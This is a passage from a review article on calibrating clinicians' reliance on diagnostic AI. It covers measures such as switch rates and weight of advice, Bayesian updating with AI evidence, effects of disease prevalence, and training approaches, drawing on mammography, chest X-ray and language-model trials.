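# Interventions to calibrate clinicians' reliance on accurate diagnostic AI

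## Accurate AI advice and the two ways clinicians misuse it

Diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes information about a patient, like an X-ray or a written case history, and returns output to inform the diagnosis, such as a named disease, a probability, a flag on an image, or a recommendation. Each output about one patient is a piece of AI advice. In most current uses, a clinician reads the advice and makes the decision, so the patient's benefit depends on both the software's accuracy and how the clinician uses the advice.

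Most authorized medical AI works on images. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane counts more than 1,100 AI radiology devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, roughly three-quarters of the total. Breast screening is a typical example. Lunit's software scores regions of a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) from 0 to 100 for suspicion of cancer and outlines those that reach a set threshold. The radiologist then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

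Physicians can also get advice from a large language model, a program that learned to write answers from vast amounts of text. A physician types a patient's history, examination findings and laboratory results into a chatbot such as ChatGPT and gets back a list of likely diagnoses with reasons for each. Most physicians do not yet do this. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* cites a March 2026 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA) in which 17% used AI to help with diagnoses, while 39% of physician AI users had it summarize research or standards of care.

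### The four outcomes of a disagreement

On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a mammogram shows cancer, AI advice that agrees with the clinician leaves the clinician's answer unchanged. If the two disagree, exactly one is right, and the clinician either switches to the AI's answer or keeps their own.

| | Clinician switches | Clinician stays |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, clinician first wrong | Error corrected | Under-reliance |
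| AI wrong, clinician first right | Over-reliance | Wrong advice resisted |

Under-reliance, then, means keeping one's own wrong answer when the AI's answer is right. Over-reliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong and one's own was right, or would have been right had the clinician worked alone. (On questions with more than two possible answers both parties can be wrong in different ways, and those cases fall outside the table.)

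Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, define it as a propensity to favor suggestions from automated systems. The worry in medicine is that clinicians accept such suggestions without adequate checking. Over-reliance is broader, since a clinician can also check a wrong suggestion carefully and still find it convincing. The goal is calibrated reliance, which means following AI advice more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong.

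### Correct advice that clinicians did not use

The best-known evidence of under-reliance comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a randomized trial run at the end of 2023. Fifty US physicians, about half of them still in training, had an hour to work through up to six written cases adapted from real patients. All could use their normal reference tools, and a random half also had GPT-4, the OpenAI model then used in the paid version of ChatGPT. Graders who did not know each physician's group awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps.

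The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92% when a researcher entered the same cases. Every surviving transcript from the GPT-4 group showed that the physicians had used the tool.

Some of that gap may not strictly be under-reliance. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds, whereas the physicians wrote their own, so some physicians may never have received the better answer. Goh and colleagues offered prompting as a possible explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists dismissal of correct suggestions among the other explanations and notes that the trial tested none of them.

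A more direct count requires recording the clinician's answer before and after the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer and cited sources from CORA, a language-model system that looks up medical texts before it answers, and could revise their own answer. In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. The physicians adopted the correct answer in 110 of these and kept a wrong one in the other 61, more than a third. Radiologists seem to show a similar pattern, based on a chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes that experiment as a case of automation neglect, the habit of giving AI information less weight than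 its accuracy warrants.

The 2024 trial tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and results since then have been somewhat better for assisted physicians. Feuerriegel's *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* pools 15 studies with 498 physicians and reports that language-model assistance raised diagnostic accuracy by a fifth of a standard deviation, a small gain. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a later trial of treatment decisions, in which 92 physicians scored 6.5 points higher with GPT-4 but took about two minutes longer per case. Some recent trials still find no improvement. RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which Prof. Valmed, a language model with European certification, saved time on rheumatology cases but did not make diagnoses more accurate.

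Assisted clinicians who do better than the AI alone are much harder to find. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the pairing was not shown to be superior in either the treatment trial or a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which compared AI as first and as second opinion. Chanda and colleagues' physicians did not exceed CORA's accuracy either. Other fields show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, reviewed 106 experiments from many fields. According to the summary in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, but the combination did worse than whichever party was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination fell short when the AI was the better party but produced gains when people were.

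*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 JAMA essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, argues from results like these that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a cognitive task, a physician who oversees it to correct its errors will probably make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the two mechanisms they propose. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, which they say is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is loss of skill through regular use of AI. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians, as epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) explains.

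The essay has obvious weaknesses, since nearly all its data come from written or simulated cases and two of its four authors have money or jobs in autonomous care. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to stay in the loop. Ranji gave a more useful reply in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, citing a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics where a language model improved written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change the rate of treatment failure. Even if the essay's averages are correct, they describe how clinicians have used AI so far. They don't show how much a clinician who was good at telling when the AI was wrong could add.

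### Wrong advice that clinicians followed

Experienced clinicians are not always good at that, and a mammography experiment shows how badly they can do. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recruited ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, and tracked their eye movements while they read 60 mammograms. The readers first read the set without AI, then read it again six weeks later with Lunit's software, which outlined any region that scored 10 or more. The full paper appeared in *Radiology* in July.

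The researchers had deliberately included many cases that the software got wrong. It had failed to mark a cancer in 14 cases (false negatives) and had marked something as suspicious in another 14 where the woman had no cancer (false alarms). It had been right about the other 32 cases, 26 of which were cancers.

On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% without AI (about ten cancers) to 39% with it (five or six). Because each reader had seen the same images unaided, the drop fits the "would have been right" part of the definition of over-reliance. Eye tracking showed that readers fixated on points in these images slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times a second against 0.47 without it. This may partly explain the fall in detection, but the difference is probably too small to account for all of it.

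False alarms had a smaller effect, and it was not harmful. Median specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that readers correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39% on those 14 cases. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of them, a normal mammogram. Six of the ten readers marked a false suspicion on it without the software, but only two did when they could see the software's three outlines, which had low scores of 35, 35 and 10. The low scores may have reassured them. Outlines slowed readers, however, with median reading time rising from 25 seconds with no outlines to 34 seconds with four or more.

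There are reasons to be careful with the 32-point fall. Every reader did the unaided round first, and both changes were towards fewer recalls, so a general shift in the second round could explain part of each. However, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as finding that visual search changed only where the software was wrong. The readers had little experience with the AI, and all the advice came from one vendor's product. Most importantly, the study was designed so that the software was wrong on 28 of 60 cases. The 39% figure applies only to cancers the AI had missed, so it does not estimate how many cancers a clinic using this software would miss overall.

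### Why "trust it more" and "trust it less" both fail

In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians were right in 521 of 736 decisions (71%) alone and in 608 (83%) with CORA. By the same counts, CORA itself was right in 644 (87.5%), so physicians who accepted its every answer would have got 36 more decisions right. This supports telling them to trust the AI more. But in 48 decisions the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. Physicians gave up their right answer in 17 of these, and would have done so in all 48 if they had always accepted CORA's answer.

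Distrust is no better, because physicians who ignored CORA altogether would have avoided those 17 errors but lost the 110 corrections. The best possible result, from switching only when CORA was right, would have been 692 correct decisions, or 94%. Telling clinicians to trust or distrust the AI does not achieve this, because either instruction changes their willingness to switch for good and bad advice alike.

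In breast screening, too, radiologists who discounted everything the software marks would miss real cancers to avoid a rarer kind of error. Taib and colleagues' result alone doesn't justify discounting the software. Pesapane points to another paper in Radiology, published a week later, in which AI support raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists. Gommers, interviewed about her own eye-tracking study in RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, considers the risk of wrong AI information in mammography relatively low because several studies have found AI as good as radiologists at the task.

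Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025) examined 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians, in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*. Clinicians who distrusted AI beforehand tended to agree with its recommendations less, and wrong advice often lowered diagnostic performance. Raising trust without improving clinicians' ability to spot errors can therefore leave them performing worse than they would without AI. Jackson and colleagues recommend "appropriate trust", which means trust that matches how good the AI is relative to the clinician.

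Explanations of the AI's reasoning had mixed effects. Of 13 studies that measured performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more damaging. Chanda and colleagues found a similar pattern with citations. When physicians judged that at least one cited source supported CORA's answer, they adopted correct advice more often (77% against 34%) but resisted wrong advice less often (35% against 92%). The second comparison includes only 48 decisions, and the citations were not randomly assigned, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

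The review also shows that evidence on reliance is limited. Thirty-three of the 45 studies measured performance, but only two measured how much clinicians agreed with wrong advice. A study that reports only higher accuracy, or only more agreement with the AI, cannot show whether clinicians became better at telling good advice from bad.

### Causes, and the interventions that address them

Clinicians go wrong with accurate AI for several different reasons, and each of the main interventions starts from one of them.

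Some clinicians do not know how to use the tool. In Goh and colleagues' trial, 29 of the 50 physicians had never used a language model or used one less than once a month, and the researchers suggested training in how to write prompts. Training for image readers is more likely to cover the kinds of cases in which the software tends to fail. Training may not help much, since the few studies Jackson and colleagues found on clinicians' knowledge of AI reported either no effect on decision-making performance or a harmful one.

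Clinicians can know how to use a tool well without knowing how often it is right. The remedy is to tell them its measured past accuracy, overall or by type of case. One study in the review found that performance figures raised clinicians' trust, which helps only if their trust was too low. These figures can also go out of date. Paola Clauser, a radiologist who wrote an editorial on the mammography experiment, warned in remarks quoted by Hall that a software update can change an AI system's performance without even experienced radiologists noticing. She advised each institution to test its system regularly on cases from its own population.

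The third cause is that clinicians rarely learn how their decisions turned out. Chanda and colleagues never told their physicians whether a recommendation had been correct, and a physician in that position cannot find out that persuasive citations are misleading. Performance feedback shows clinicians whether they, the AI or both were right, or how often they overrule the AI and how often they are right to do so. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues for such feedback in general and notes that neither AI confidence nor AI explanations accounted for why some human–AI combinations in Vaccaro and colleagues' review did better than others. Pesapane proposes a simple local version, in which radiologists write one line every time they and the AI disagree, so that after a year the department has a record of where the tool fails on its own patients.

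The last cause involves timing and attention. A clinician who sees the AI's answer first may never form an independent view, or may search the image less thoroughly, as the mammography readers seem to have done. A commit-first protocol therefore has the clinician record an answer before seeing the AI's. Pesapane calls this the cheapest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer, though the one study of order in Jackson and colleagues' review found better performance when clinicians saw the AI's recommendation first. Committing first also does not by itself stop a clinician from glancing at a correct suggestion afterwards and passing over it. Some protocols therefore require a response to each disagreement, such as a second look at the image or a written reason for overruling the AI.

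## Measuring the weight clinicians give to AI advice

Any of these interventions could change how clinicians treat correct advice, wrong advice or both, so researchers need a separate measure for each. The correct switch rate is how often clinicians adopt the AI's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. The wrong switch rate is how often they adopt the AI's answer when their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Perfectly calibrated reliance would mean a correct switch rate of 100% and a wrong switch rate of 0%.

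The counts from Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study give a correct switch rate of 64% (110 of 171) and a wrong switch rate of 35% (17 of 48). The physicians were nearly twice as likely to accept advice when it was right, so they could tell good advice from bad to some degree.

Research on human–computer interaction often uses the names that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Relative AI reliance is the correct switch rate. Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice that a person resists after a right first answer, or one minus the wrong switch rate (65% for Chanda and colleagues' physicians). A higher value is better. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses both measures for lay people choosing between a cold, influenza and dengue.

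Calculating either rate requires an answer given before the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively, and in 20 of them people answered first and could then revise. In concurrent reading, clinicians see the AI's advice from the start, so there is no first answer. Researchers can have the same clinicians read the same cases without AI on another day, as Taib and colleagues did, but some answers will differ because people don't always read an image the same way twice. Little of this work involves experts, since 20 of the 22 experiments in the review recruited novices.

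### Misuse and disuse among medical professionals

*Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, reports one of the larger sets of clinicians' answers before and after AI advice. It pools six simulated settings with more than 300 medical professionals, who interpreted knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings or one of three kinds of endoscopy. Each participant recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final diagnosis. In most settings, the researchers set the AI's accuracy at about 80%.

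The clinician's first answer, the AI's advice and the clinician's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. Cabitza and colleagues call over-reliance "misuse", where the clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. They call under-reliance "disuse", where the clinician's first answer is wrong and the final answer is still wrong despite right advice.

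Participants switched to the AI's answer in 28% of disagreements, and disuse (rejecting correct advice) was more common than misuse (following wrong advice). The paper reports both errors as log-odds, and the pooled values in its text and table differ. Both sets of values convert to similar switch rates, about 33% to 36% for correct advice and 14% to 18% for wrong advice. These professionals therefore rejected most of the wrong advice, but also about two-thirds of the correct advice. The average gain in accuracy is also uncertain, because the abstract reports 2 percentage points and the results section reports 3.5.

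Radiologists reading knee scans accepted only about one in seven pieces of correct AI advice, and their accuracy rose by 1 point. Orthopedic specialists reading spinal X-rays accepted roughly three-quarters, and their accuracy rose by 9 points even though the AI was less accurate than they were on average. Only seven specialists took part, reading 12 images each, so this comparison is tentative.

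Cabitza and colleagues also propose a single score for appropriate reliance, which was 28%. The score is a share of all cases, including the large majority in which the AI agreed with the clinician, so it doesn't show what share of disagreements clinicians handled well. When the AI and the clinician were both right, the case counts as appropriate only if the clinician then became more confident, which is impossible for a clinician who was already fully confident. The two switch rates are therefore more informative.

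### Why agreement and stated trust are not enough

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all final decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. Neither measure depends on whether the person or the AI was right. Hospitals can measure agreement more easily than switching because they don't need to record the clinician's answer before the clinician sees the AI's.

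Two clinicians can have the same switch fraction but different accuracy. Suppose each disagrees with the AI in 100 cases, the AI is right in 80 of them, and each clinician switches to the AI's answer in 50. One switches only when the AI is right and ends with 70 correct answers. The other switches in all 20 cases where the AI is wrong and in 30 where it is right, and ends with 30 correct answers.

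Data from practice have the same limitation. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed more than 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with 84% of the software's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year. The rejection rate can't show whether they had learned that the software was usually right or had stopped checking it carefully. Follow-up scans add only a little evidence about who was right. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot against the software's advice, 54% of later scans within 30 days showed no clot according to both the radiologist and the software. Some of those overrides were probably mistakes, but clots can also dissolve with treatment.

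Asking clinicians how much they trust the AI is easier still, but their answers predict behavior only moderately well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behavior. Even a perfect correlation would show only how often people follow advice, not whether they follow it at the right times. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) measured trust and the two kinds of relative reliance separately in 223 dermatologists.

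*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes two ways people lose accuracy when using AI advice. They can follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or they can be unable to tell when it is right. An intervention may change only how often people follow the AI and still appear to improve their judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants corrected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often participants followed advice did not differ measurably between correct and wrong advice. The combined measure probably rose because people followed the AI more and the AI was usually right.

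### Weight of advice

Clinicians often give a probability and not a yes or no, and they can then move part of the way towards the AI. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A clinician who first puts the chance of pneumonia at 20% and raises it to 35% after seeing an AI estimate of 80% has moved 15 of a possible 60 points, which is a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the clinician ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The measure captures changes that switch rates miss, because with a cutoff of 50%, for example, both 20% and 35% count as "no pneumonia".

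In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, doctors and nurses estimated how likely patients with advanced cancer were to die soon, then received advice attributed either to an algorithm or to another clinician. The mean weight was 0.44 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the clinician, but individual responses varied widely (standard deviations 0.36 and 0.33). In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, general practitioners' final estimates were closer to an algorithm's than to their own first estimates, which corresponds to a weight above 0.5. The study still concluded that they discounted the advice, because an evidence-based algorithm deserved more weight.

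No single weight is right for all advice. If two sources are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging them (a weight of 0.5) is a sensible default, and a more accurate adviser should get more weight. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and unstable when the two are close.

A weight above 1 can be correct, too. If half of all patients have a disease, a clinician might put one patient's probability of having it at 70% based on the patient's history, while an AI puts it at 80% based on an unrelated blood test. Each has found separate evidence for the disease, so together they justify a probability of about 90%. A clinician who moves from 70% to 90% correctly gives the AI's advice a weight of 2. Judging whether clinicians give advice too little weight therefore requires a rule for combining evidence.

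### Combining evidence in odds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability, and it is simplest in odds. A 20% probability of disease means odds of 1 to 4, because for every patient with the disease there are four without it. To update these odds, we multiply them by the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is in patients with the disease than in patients without it.

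Suppose a clinician puts the odds of disease at 1 to 4 and the AI output has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the AI's evidence is independent of the clinician's, the new odds are 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. Independent here means that, once we know whether a patient has the disease, the clinician's findings don't help predict the AI's output.

A clinician who gives the AI evidence half its proper weight raises the likelihood ratio to the power of 0.5. A ratio of 9 is then reduced to 3, so prior odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. If the cutoff for treatment is 50%, this clinician does not treat the patient, although the evidence supports treatment.

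An AI system usually displays a probability rather than a likelihood ratio, which makes its evidence harder to weigh. If a finding is present in 10% of patients, the odds before any evidence are 1 to 9. An AI probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, so the AI's evidence has multiplied the odds by 9. In this case, a displayed 50% is fairly strong evidence that the finding is present, although it can seem uninformative.

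### The chest X-ray experiment

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) used this framework to measure how 227 professional radiologists combine AI predictions with their own evidence. The cases came from 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI was CheXpert, an academic image classifier that uses only the X-ray to give a probability for each finding on a list. Radiologists used a slider to report their own probability for each finding and recommended whether to treat or follow up.

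All the radiologists saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers used three designs because each has a weakness that the others help compensate for.

| Design | Radiologists | What each one read | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cases | 159 | 15 patients in each of the four conditions, none twice | No answers with and without AI for the same patient |
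| Repeated cases | 33 | 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart | Radiologists might remember earlier sessions |
| AI added on second reading | 35 | 50 patients without AI, then the same 50 with it | A second look could itself change the answer |

Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers had five experienced chest radiologists assess every case and counted a finding as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with those radiologists. The results also held when the researchers defined the reference standard in several other ways.

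The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Accuracy here is the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher probability than one without it. The AI scored 0.85, and a statistical model that made the best use of both the AI and the radiologist scored 0.88, so combining them could improve on the AI alone.

With AI, the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but the radiologists' accuracy did not improve significantly on average. Clinical history did improve it, reducing the average distance from the expert standard by 4%.

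The average effect was flat because AI helped in some cases and did harm in others. Radiologists did better with AI when it gave a probability close to zero and worse when it gave one in the middle of the range. They also did better with it if they had been unsure, and worse if they had been confident that a finding was absent. Someone who combined evidence correctly would not do worse on average with more information in any of these groups.

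Distrust does not seem to explain the result. Before starting, participants studied the AI's measured performance and 50 example cases. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the same 227 radiologists over 15 findings and found a similarly small average change in accuracy, from 90.1% without AI to 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more, by about half a point for each standard deviation. This is only a correlation, and it was not statistically significant in some of Martin's alternative analyses, but it suggests that clinicians need to know how reliable they are as well as how reliable the AI is.

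### Underweighting and double counting

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation that extends Bayes' rule with two weights:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

When both weights are 1, this is Bayes' rule, provided the likelihood ratio accounts for what the radiologist already knows. The clinician who reached 43% had b = 0.5 and d = 1. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect when b is smaller than d and automation bias when b is larger.

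They estimated the weights from the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without AI. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, which indicates clear automation neglect. With these weights, a radiologist whose own odds were 1 to 4 and who received an AI likelihood ratio of 9 would arrive at a probability of about 34%, half the 69% that Bayes' rule gives for independent evidence.

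In that model, radiologists also made another mistake, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. They behaved as though the AI's evidence were independent of their own, even though both came largely from the same X-ray, so in effect they counted some evidence twice. Models in which radiologists allowed for the overlap fitted much worse, with misfit scores of 29 and 32, compared with 3 for the model in which they ignored it.

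Giving the AI more weight corrects automation neglect. A radiologist whose only mistake is to underweight the AI adjusts their judgment in the right direction but not far enough, so if the AI changes their decision, the new decision is the right one given all the evidence. AI therefore always helps such a radiologist, and increasing b, the weight they give it, helps more until b reaches 1.

Underweighting the AI's advice reduces the error, however, when the radiologist double counts evidence. Suppose the radiologist's own odds are again 1 to 4 and the AI's likelihood ratio is 9, but the AI is responding to a faint shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account. The AI's output adds no new information, so the right estimate is still 20%. A radiologist who treats the output as independent evidence reaches 69% at full weight and 43% at half weight. An intervention that persuaded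 the radiologist to trust the AI fully would therefore make the estimate worse.

The overlap can reverse the meaning of the advice. If 10% of patients have a finding and the AI gives a probability of 50%, that output taken alone is evidence for the finding. But a radiologist who has already seen an obvious opacity should expect the AI to give a higher probability, so 50% is a reason for doubt. When the AI gave probabilities between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, whereas correct updating would have lowered them.

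Agarwal and colleagues classified assessments by how radiologists who ignored the overlap would respond to AI. Such radiologists would move in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and AI reduced accuracy in those. In another 52.4%, they would move in the right direction but possibly too far, and accuracy fell there too. AI improved accuracy only in the remaining 25.1%, where they would move in the right direction and not too far.

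These weights describe the average radiologist, but individuals varied, and 48% did better with AI. CheXpert also dates from 2019, so the numbers may not carry over to current products. The distinction between the two mistakes should carry over, since any AI that reads the same image as the clinician will share evidence with them. That distinction also led the researchers to analyze which cases should go to the AI alone, the radiologist alone or both. For interventions, it means that clinicians need some idea of whether the AI has found something they have not already considered.

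### When an intervention improves accuracy

Few interventions both raise the correct switch rate and lower the wrong switch rate. When both rates move in the same direction, whether clinicians benefit depends on how often the AI is right when they disagree with it.

Take the disagreements in which exactly one of the two is right, and let q be the share in which it is the AI. Clinicians end up correct if they switch when the AI is right or stay when it is wrong. With C for the correct switch rate and W for the wrong switch rate:

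accuracy on disagreements = q × C + (1 − q) × (1 − W)

If an intervention changes the switch rates but not the clinicians' first answers, then:

change in accuracy = q × (change in C) − (1 − q) × (change in W)

A hypothetical intervention makes clinicians more skeptical, lowering the correct switch rate by 10 points and the wrong switch rate by 30. The table shows its effect on 100 disagreements.

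| AI right in (q) | Corrections lost | Errors avoided | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 (0.5) | 5 | 15 | 10 more correct |
| 75 of 100 (0.75) | 7.5 | 7.5 | none |
| 90 of 100 (0.9) | 9 | 3 | 6 fewer correct |

The same change in clinicians' behavior would produce a gain of 10 points in a trial where the AI is wrong in half of all disagreements, but a loss of 6 points in a clinic where it is right in nine out of ten. Trials that include many deliberate AI errors can therefore make an intervention look beneficial when it would harm clinical practice.

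The opposite mistake is also possible. An intervention that raises both switch rates by 20 points gains 16 points at q = 0.9 and nothing at q = 0.5, so simple compliance can look beneficial in a trial with a nearly perfect AI.

It is easy to confuse q with the AI's overall accuracy, but it depends on the clinician too. If D is the share of all cases in which exactly one of them is right, then:

q = 0.5 + (AI accuracy − clinician accuracy) / (2 × D)

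An AI that is as accurate as the clinician is right in half of their disagreements, even if both are right 95% of the time. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the AI was about 17 percentage points more accurate than the physicians. Exactly one of them was right in about 30% of cases, and the AI was right in about 78% of those (q = 0.78). The skeptical intervention would have lowered these physicians' accuracy on disagreements by about 1 percentage point. The same intervention could help a specialist who is as accurate as the AI but harm a less accurate trainee in the same hospital.

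Accuracy gives all errors the same weight, although a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary recall. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment made treatment decisions as if a false positive were about half as bad as a false negative. Researchers can allow for this in a trial by applying the formula separately to cases where the AI reports disease and cases where it does not, then giving more weight to the worse errors.

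Researchers have good reason to include extra AI errors in a trial, because an accurate AI makes few real ones and a trial with only three could not measure the wrong switch rate. They can keep the extra errors if they report both switch rates and calculate the net effect with the value of q from the clinic where the AI will be used. This works only if clinicians behave in the clinic as they did in the trial, and the trial's mix of patients can also affect their behavior.

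### Disease prevalence in reader studies

Reader studies usually include a much higher proportion of cases with disease than clinics see. Fewer than one in a hundred women at a typical screening round has breast cancer, so a realistic set of 100 mammograms might include no cancers. In Taib and colleagues' set, two-thirds of the cases were cancers.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined how the proportion of cancer cases in a set of mammograms affects the radiologists reading them. The study used 758 screening mammograms from the Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, half of them from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three breast radiologists shared the work of reading every image twice and discussing the suspicious ones, as in normal Swedish practice. They did this first without AI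 and then, six weeks later, with Lunit's software. The hospital's records contained the original radiologists' decisions on the same images.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study with AI | 75% | 86% |

The largest differences between the study and the original screening appeared before anyone used AI. The study radiologists caught many more of the cancers but would have recalled a third of the healthy women, compared with 2% in the original screening. Nobody had told them how common cancer was in the set, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed and became more willing to call an image suspicious. Prevalence may not explain the whole difference, because different people read the images in the two settings and the study radiologists had no access to earlier mammograms.

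With AI, the radiologists found 23 fewer cancers (they missed 39 they had caught before and caught 16 they had missed) and would have recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Total accuracy rose from 74% to 80%. But much of that gain came from reducing false alarms, which were rare in the original screening, so a clinic where radiologists already clear 98% of healthy women would not get that part of the gain.

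AI might slightly increase cancer detection among readers who start with the same sensitivity and specificity as the original radiologists. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found that AI pulled readers towards its own balance of the two. The readers in the study had become unusually suspicious, so this pull led them to detect fewer cancers. The original radiologists, before their consensus discussions, had caught 64% of the cancers and cleared 96% of the healthy women. The software on its own caught 69% and also cleared 96%, as the researchers had set its threshold to match the specificity of radiologists in ordinary screening.

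Prevalence also changes how often a switch is right. Two of the radiologists, who shared one reading position, switched from "suspicious" to "clear" after AI advice in 66 cases, and 41 of those women (62%) were healthy. If the radiologists switched at the same rates in a population where 1% of women had cancer, more than 99% of such switches would be right. For every 10,000 women, there would be about 1,070 fewer false suspicions and between six and seven more missed cancers at this first reading. A clinic would have to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable, and the 62% from the enriched set would be of little help in that decision.

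## Training clinicians to work with diagnostic AI

Courses on AI for clinicians teach different things, so they could change different switch rates. They can be divided into four kinds, although many courses combine them.

| Training | What the trainee does | Switch rate it should change |
|---|---|---|
| General AI literacy | Learns how a type of AI works, how to write prompts and how to check the answers | Correct rate up through better use, wrong rate down through checking |
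| Onboarding | Studies one system's output on sample cases, next to the right diagnoses | Correct rate up where the system is strong, wrong rate down where it is weak |
| Failure practice | Works through cases where the AI's advice is wrong | Wrong rate down |
| Self-assessment | Diagnoses cases, guesses their own score and then sees the real one | Correct rate up for overconfident clinicians, wrong rate down for underconfident ones |

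Any of these can also move a switch rate in the wrong direction. A clinician who has just watched a system fail several times may distrust all its advice, and a course that makes people comfortable with a chatbot may lead them to accept its mistakes too. A good test of training therefore needs an untrained comparison group and separate results for right and wrong advice, but very few studies have both.

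### General AI literacy

A trial in Pakistan tested how physicians handle wrong AI advice after a fairly long course. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

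Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual references. A randomly chosen half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

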